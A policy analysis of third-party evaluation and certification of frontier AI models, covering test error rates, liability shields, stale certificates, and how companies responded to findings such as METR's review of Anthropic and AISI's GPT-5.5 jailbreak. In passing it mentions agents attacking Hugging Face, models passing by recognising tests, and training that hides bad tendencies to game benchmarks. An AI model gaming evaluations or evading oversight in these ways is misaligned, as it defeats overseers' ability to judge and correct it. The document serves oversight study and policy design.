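The most serious difficulty seems to be measuring risk. Drug trials test for harms that regulators already know about and that occur often enough to count. AI testers also tend to look for harms they have thought of, and Carpenter and Ezell compare this to banks' pre-2008 stress tests, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. If a test's error rates are unknown, a regulator with the power to refuse a model can still do so, but it will be relying mostly on what it believed before the test.

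Approval at release also comes too late for some risks. An unreleased model can be stolen or cause harm during testing, whereas a failed drug usually harms nobody once it is shelved. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after they wrote, has made that question more pressing.

Even in medicine, regulators struggle to enforce requirements that apply after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. A regulator that approved AI models on condition of later monitoring might have the same trouble.

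Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation to remove some of the obstacles to an approval system for AI, and they do not conclude that such a system is impossible. They take no position on whether approval is the best system even for drugs.

The case for requiring approval is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Models with published weights are also the easiest for other people to change, so an approval test would have to include attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss did. Evaluators who tested only the version the developer intends to publish would learn little about the versions people will eventually use.

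### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

A government can make a certificate valuable without making it compulsory by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers "civil immunity" for harm caused by a certified model, in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises another early draft, which would have created a rebuttable presumption. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

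Legislators dropped both ideas. The law now says that an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. This clause refers only to the audit having taken place, so courts will have to decide how much its findings matter. Connecticut's pilot offers companies slightly more. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state's Department of Consumer Protection can choose up to five IVOs, and that companies they verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

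Supporters of protection can point out that developers need some reward for joining a voluntary system. A developer that commissions an audit creates a document that its opponents may use in court, as Capital One discovered after its data breach. Without protection, cautious lawyers might advise against looking for problems. An expert certifier may also be a better judge of safeguards than a jury that sees them only after an accident.

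The cost is that the developer has less reason to do more than the certifier asks. Suppose a certified model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a new safeguard costing $20 million would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. The developer's own saving depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for:

| Effect of the certificate | Share of harm the developer expects to pay for | Developer's saving from the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
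|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $50 million | Yes |
| Relevant evidence | 80% | $40 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | 30% | $15 million | No |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

The 80% and 30% are illustrative, since no court has yet applied such rules to a certified frontier model. At these costs, the developer stops buying the safeguard once it expects to pay for less than 40% of the harm. The certifier could solve the problem by requiring the safeguard, but it would have to know about the safeguard and keep its standard up to date.

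Protection from liability also makes evaluator shopping more profitable. In the earlier example, a developer that tried up to five evaluators had a 67% chance of getting a dangerous model passed, at a cost of about $2 million. If a certificate removed $100 million of expected liability, the developer could expect to save far more than it spent.

Protecting certified developers from liability would do the most harm for ordinary accidents. It would do less harm for catastrophes, because liability is already a weak deterrent to them, but evaluators' tests are also least reliable for those risks. California's final wording is a sensible compromise, since a court can give weight to a rigorous audit and ignore a superficial one.

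### When does a certificate go stale?

A certificate describes a model as it was when tested, but developers keep changing their models afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new review.

The risk from small updates can add up quickly. Suppose a model has passed Test A, which leaves a 2.4% risk that it is dangerous, and each later update has a 0.5% chance of making a safe model dangerous. The risk passes the regulator's 5% limit at the sixth update. If the developer updates the model every week, a yearly certificate would be out of date after six weeks, and the risk would be about 25% by the end of the year. Nobody has measured the real chance per update, which would vary with the size of the change.

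A certificate should therefore expire after the model has changed by a specified amount or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. The developer could report every update, and the evaluator could decide which ones need a new test. SB 813's early draft usefully limited protection to developers whose model was certified when the victim was injured, and the certifier could withdraw the certificate before then.

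Repeating the same test mainly catches dangers that have appeared since the last test. If a model passed the first time because it recognised the test, it will probably recognise it again. Renewing a certificate should therefore involve some new methods as well as the old ones.

Illinois's audits will stay useful longer than model tests because they examine how a company works. If the company has a sound procedure for testing each new model and follows it, last year's audit still provides some reassurance about this year's model. But a company can follow a good procedure and still approve a dangerous model, and the auditor may never have tested that model.

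Even a current certificate can do harm if people assume it covers more than it does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is difficult to predict how people will use a system. A hospital or power company might see a certificate and use the model for work it was never tested on.

A certificate can cancel the benefit of the test if it leads customers to expose themselves to more potential harm. A model that passes Test A is about a quarter as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, so expected harm would rise if customers' exposure grew more than about fourfold. A pass on the much weaker Test B lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%, so an increase in exposure of about 11% would be enough to cancel the benefit. A certificate should therefore give equal prominence to the result and to what the evaluator did not test.

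### What should a bad result trigger?

American laws focus more on rewarding companies for audits than on stopping models with bad results. For dangerous capabilities, the emphasis should be reversed, because a model's success on a test is usually stronger evidence that it has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. A law could reasonably let a regulator pause a release after one clear demonstration of a dangerous capability, without treating one clean result as proof of safety.

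Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed a draft bill to Congress with a much higher bar. The government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage at stake. A high bar protects companies from arbitrary orders. But if courts took "imminent" to mean that the disaster was more likely than not, even a fail on Test A would not be enough, since it raises the estimated risk to only 47%. A regulator that thought a 5% risk was too dangerous would still have to allow the release.

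The EU's AI Office can already act without proof that a disaster is close, because the AI Act requires only a serious and substantiated concern. Under the American framework, officials who discovered a dangerous hacking ability during their 30 days of access could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the developer could refuse because the framework is voluntary.

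## Do evaluation findings change what regulators and companies do?

Existing laws mostly leave developers to decide what to do about a bad result. An evaluation can change what people believe about a model, what companies and governments say about it, and what they do, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release. One of these can change without the others. For example, a company may correct a misleading sentence in a risk report without changing the model, or fix a fault without mentioning it.

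Beliefs are harder to observe than statements or actions, and nobody seems to have published a study of how officials change their risk estimates after a real evaluation. Statements are easy to find, but actions often take place inside a company, so outsiders usually know only what the company chooses to report.

### The response to 179 serious findings

The main evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then narrowed these down:

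| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Of those 179, findings without one | 154 (86%) |

A finding counted as adverse only if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks makes the result harder for the companies to dismiss but leaves out harms that no framework covers. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not adjust them later to make companies look better or worse.

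A company counted as having responded to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific step it had taken, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed that step to the finding. A new filter that a company announced without mentioning the evaluation would not count.

The Belfer Center study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but governments took binding action in only one case.

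The study counts findings rather than separate decisions. The reports contained about 2.5 findings each on average, so a company that ignored one long report could account for several of the 154. The study also covers only published findings, so it would miss a fault that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before release, which may be the most common kind of success. It would also miss a bad result that a company used its contract to keep unpublished.

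### What does a missing response reveal?

The 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. They may have fixed some of the faults without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. If companies publicly credited only some of their fixes, the true share of findings they fixed would be higher than 14%:

| Share of fixes that companies publicly credit to the finding | Share of findings they fixed |
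|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The study cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Companies have several reasons to keep quiet. Describing a fix in detail might help attackers get around it, and admitting that a fault existed might be used against them in a lawsuit. Evaluators often can't supply the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while the company wrote its own summary of their main findings. Brundage and colleagues add that system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, vary greatly in how they describe outsiders' involvement.

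Some findings may never reach the companies they affect. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that many researchers do not report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and an established reporting channel. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, rewards for finding flaws, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. This problem probably explains less of the Belfer result, since companies can read published reports, but a developer could still miss an academic paper about a competitor's model that applies to its own.

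For a single finding, a missing response is therefore weak evidence that the company did nothing. If companies fixed half of all serious findings and publicly credited 28% of those fixes, 14% of findings would get a public response, as in the study. The lack of a response would then lower the chance that a fault had been fixed only from 50% to 42%. If companies had to report their fixes and did so 95% of the time, it would lower that chance to about 5%. A duty to respond would therefore help regulators tell which faults remain, even if it led to no extra fixes.

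If the true response rate is close to 14%, better tests would achieve little until companies acted on more of the results. Out of 100 dangerous models, Test A flags 80. If companies fixed 14% of those, they would fix about 11 models. A perfect test would flag all 100, and companies would fix 14. If they kept Test A but responded to 50% of its findings, they would fix 40.

### METR and Anthropic's February risk report

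In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could not use them to rule anything out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if every respondent had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen the most reassuring answer.

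METR thought the wording might also have encouraged low estimates. The survey's text described it as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those who gave reassuring answers. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

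Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. This was inaccurate because one participant had never directly answered the question. The other 15 put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Even if AI can't replace human researchers completely, it could greatly accelerate progress, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the research direction.

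METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated an important field of research. Neither the developer nor a regulator could have had the evidence from those months of use on the day of release. In this case, an outside review added new grounds for the developer's conclusion but did not change it, and the review came too late to affect the release.

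Unusually, METR produced two versions of the review. It started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered both versions on 27 April. The original version assessed Anthropic's report as it then stood. The other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, and dropped one minor objection and a significant one about the misreported survey answer. Its verdict on how Anthropic presented its evidence was more favourable because METR expected a summary to be corrected, although the survey itself was no stronger. METR recommends that readers use the original version.

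Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This gave outsiders some protection, because they would have noticed if no review had appeared.

METR had followed a similar procedure a few weeks earlier for Anthropic's separate report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. METR (2026) says it reviewed a version dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March. Anthropic had already written the revised text here, which is better evidence of a response than an expected change.

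METR's criticisms of the February report may have had a larger effect later. METR had asked Anthropic to consider how AI could speed up research without fully automating it, and to report measures that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its own research. The timing is consistent with METR's influence, but Anthropic may have planned to do this anyway. The change would meet the Belfer study's definition of a response only if Anthropic credited METR.

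External review of these reports is also still partly optional. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, though METR later reviewed a section of it.

### AISI and GPT-5.5's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute had a more direct effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before the release, its experts found a jailbreak that got the model to help with malicious hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI says that it addressed the problem and that the final version blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks in OpenAI's own red-teaming campaigns, which simulate attacks.

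But AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little too harsh, since OpenAI's campaigns are also evidence. However, blocking jailbreaks that testers have already verified is easier than withstanding a skilled attacker looking for a new one, and AISI had just shown that it could find one.

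A second outside test can be very useful after a developer has tried to fix a problem. Suppose such fixes work 70% of the time. If a retest would catch 80% of failed fixes and never reject a working one, a clean result would raise the probability that the fix works from 70% to 92%. The retest should also cost less than the original evaluation, because the evaluator already has the tools and knows where to start.

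The AI Security Institute (AISI) has long recognised that one finding should lead to more testing, and its account of its first year describes three tiers of tests. Quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, AISI adds another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of expert testing. AISI also wanted to retest models after major updates, such as new tools, but getting access in time is difficult. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk.

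A company's claim to have fixed a bad tendency in a model is harder to check than a claim to have blocked a jailbreak. Cotra notes that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether they have just trained their models to do well on those benchmarks. A developer could respond to a bad result promptly, publicly and in good faith, and still improve the model's score without fixing the tendency.

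### What governments did

The clearest example in 2026 of a government influencing a developer's plans was a White House request to Anthropic over the deployment of a model, described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The request did not depend on a published test result. The White House had no specific legal power to block a deployment and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing would have risked making a poor relationship worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

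Such a request can be effective, perhaps more so than a formal recommendation. But without a threshold, outsiders can't tell which evidence persuaded officials or whether they would treat another company's model the same way. Developers also can't learn from the decision what result would satisfy the government next time. The voluntary testing framework that followed in summer 2026 introduced a threshold for hacking ability, but the threshold was classified.

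In its first year, AISI proposed identifying capabilities that would pose severe risks, deciding beforehand which test results would show that a model had them, and linking those results to specific actions. A regulator that does this commits itself before it knows which company will be affected. It also makes the effect of an evaluation easy to trace, because anyone can compare the result with the threshold and the action taken.

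### Has a favourable evaluation proved wrong?

No outside evaluation of a frontier model seems to have given a clean result that later events clearly contradicted. The nearest case is Apollo Research's July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published two days before copies of the model joined the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo's finding was too narrow for the attack to disprove it, but anyone who took it as general reassurance about the model would have been misled.

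Anthropic's staff survey is a clearer example of a reassuring statement that turned out to be wrong. METR, an outsider with access to the details, found that the company had summarised its own evidence incorrectly. The error did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion, but METR could not have known from the public report alone that one of the 16 answers was missing.

The shortage of known failures is weak evidence of how often evaluators are wrong, because a false pass usually comes to light only if the model causes visible harm or someone tests it again. If evaluators had wrongly passed ten dangerous models, and each had an independent 10% chance of causing a public incident by now, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of them had caused one.

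### Evaluations compared with incidents

Incidents have led to larger changes than any single evaluation. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026. The companies promised to admit embedded evaluators in the same period.

| Case | What people believed | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
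| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Both still thought the risk very low, but METR for different reasons | METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey | METR's review records no change to the model or its safeguards |
| AISI's test of GPT-5.5 | AISI learned that experts could defeat the safeguards | OpenAI said it had fixed the problem | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
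| The incidents of 2026 | Some researchers and company leaders came to see loss of control as urgent | Anthropic and OpenAI promised more outside access | Both reported slowing some training |

AISI gave OpenAI a working attack that the company could reproduce and try to block. METR gave Anthropic a criticism of an argument, and the natural response was to improve the argument. Evaluators will probably have more success getting a company to change its model if they can demonstrate a specific failure. This is harder for the most serious risks, because evaluators can't safely demonstrate a catastrophe.

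Comparing evaluations with incidents is somewhat unfair to evaluations, because incidents are public and embarrassing, while a disaster that an evaluation prevents goes unseen. Evaluators also help people learn from incidents, as METR did when it established why agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a system that acts mainly after harm has occurred is unsuited to risks that may leave no chance to correct a mistake.

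### Follow-up duties in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American aviation, medicine and accounting each offer a different way to do this.

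The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, has no power to enforce its recommendations. But the Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, and must give reasons if it refuses to follow it. Like the Board, an AI evaluator can find a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Ninety days would be too long for a model due for release next week, so findings made before release would need a shorter deadline.

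When the Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and owners may not fly an aircraft that does not comply. The closest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model.

A drug manufacturer that receives a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration normally has 15 working days to explain how it will correct the violations. The agency closes the case only after verifying that the company has made the corrections. The handling of GPT-5.5 lacked this verification step.

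Accounting has one solution to the problem of confidential findings. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board finds faults in an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps that part of its report private at first, and publishes it only if the firm doesn't fix the faults to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

A similar rule would suit many AI findings, with a deadline of weeks instead of a year. It would give the developer time to repair a safeguard before attackers heard about the weakness, and a strong reason to do so. The regulator would have to withhold some details even after the deadline, since publishing a jailbreak that still worked would harm the public as well as the company. The rule would also hide successful fixes from the public, so a study like the Belfer Center's would still find few documented responses, although the regulator would know about every fix.

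Engineers in these industries can replace a cracked part and check that the new one is sound. Fixes to an AI model are harder to confirm, because blocking one jailbreak may leave many others, and further training may hide a bad tendency without removing it. A follow-up test for AI therefore has to include new attacks and new situations, and even a good test gives less assurance that the problem is fixed than checking a replacement part does.

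### When a finding forces the company to act

Companies have tried to bind themselves in advance to act on certain findings. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to take stronger precautions if there was evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the binding commitments. In an explanation quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

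The more a finding would harm a company, the more reason its staff have to avoid making it. The February survey shows how they might avoid it without anyone being dishonest. The survey was described as a way of ruling a risk level in or out, it offered no answer between 0% and 50%, and only the worrying replies were followed up. Each choice made it easier to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

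Weaker commitments reduce this pressure, but they also make the findings matter less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. An evaluator may then report a serious finding to a company that has not decided what result would be unacceptable or who would have to stop the release.

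A better solution is to keep the consequences but have an independent evaluator, rather than the company, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developer's staff would then have less opportunity to interpret the evidence in their own favour. The pressure would fall on the evaluator instead, especially one that depends on the developer for access or fees. A duty to reply within a fixed time creates less pressure than an automatic pause, because a company can accept that a finding is correct and still argue that the model is safe enough to release. Such a duty is probably right for most findings. If an evaluation clearly demonstrates a catastrophic capability, a written reply would be too weak, and a regulator would need the power to hold the release until someone outside the company had checked the fix.
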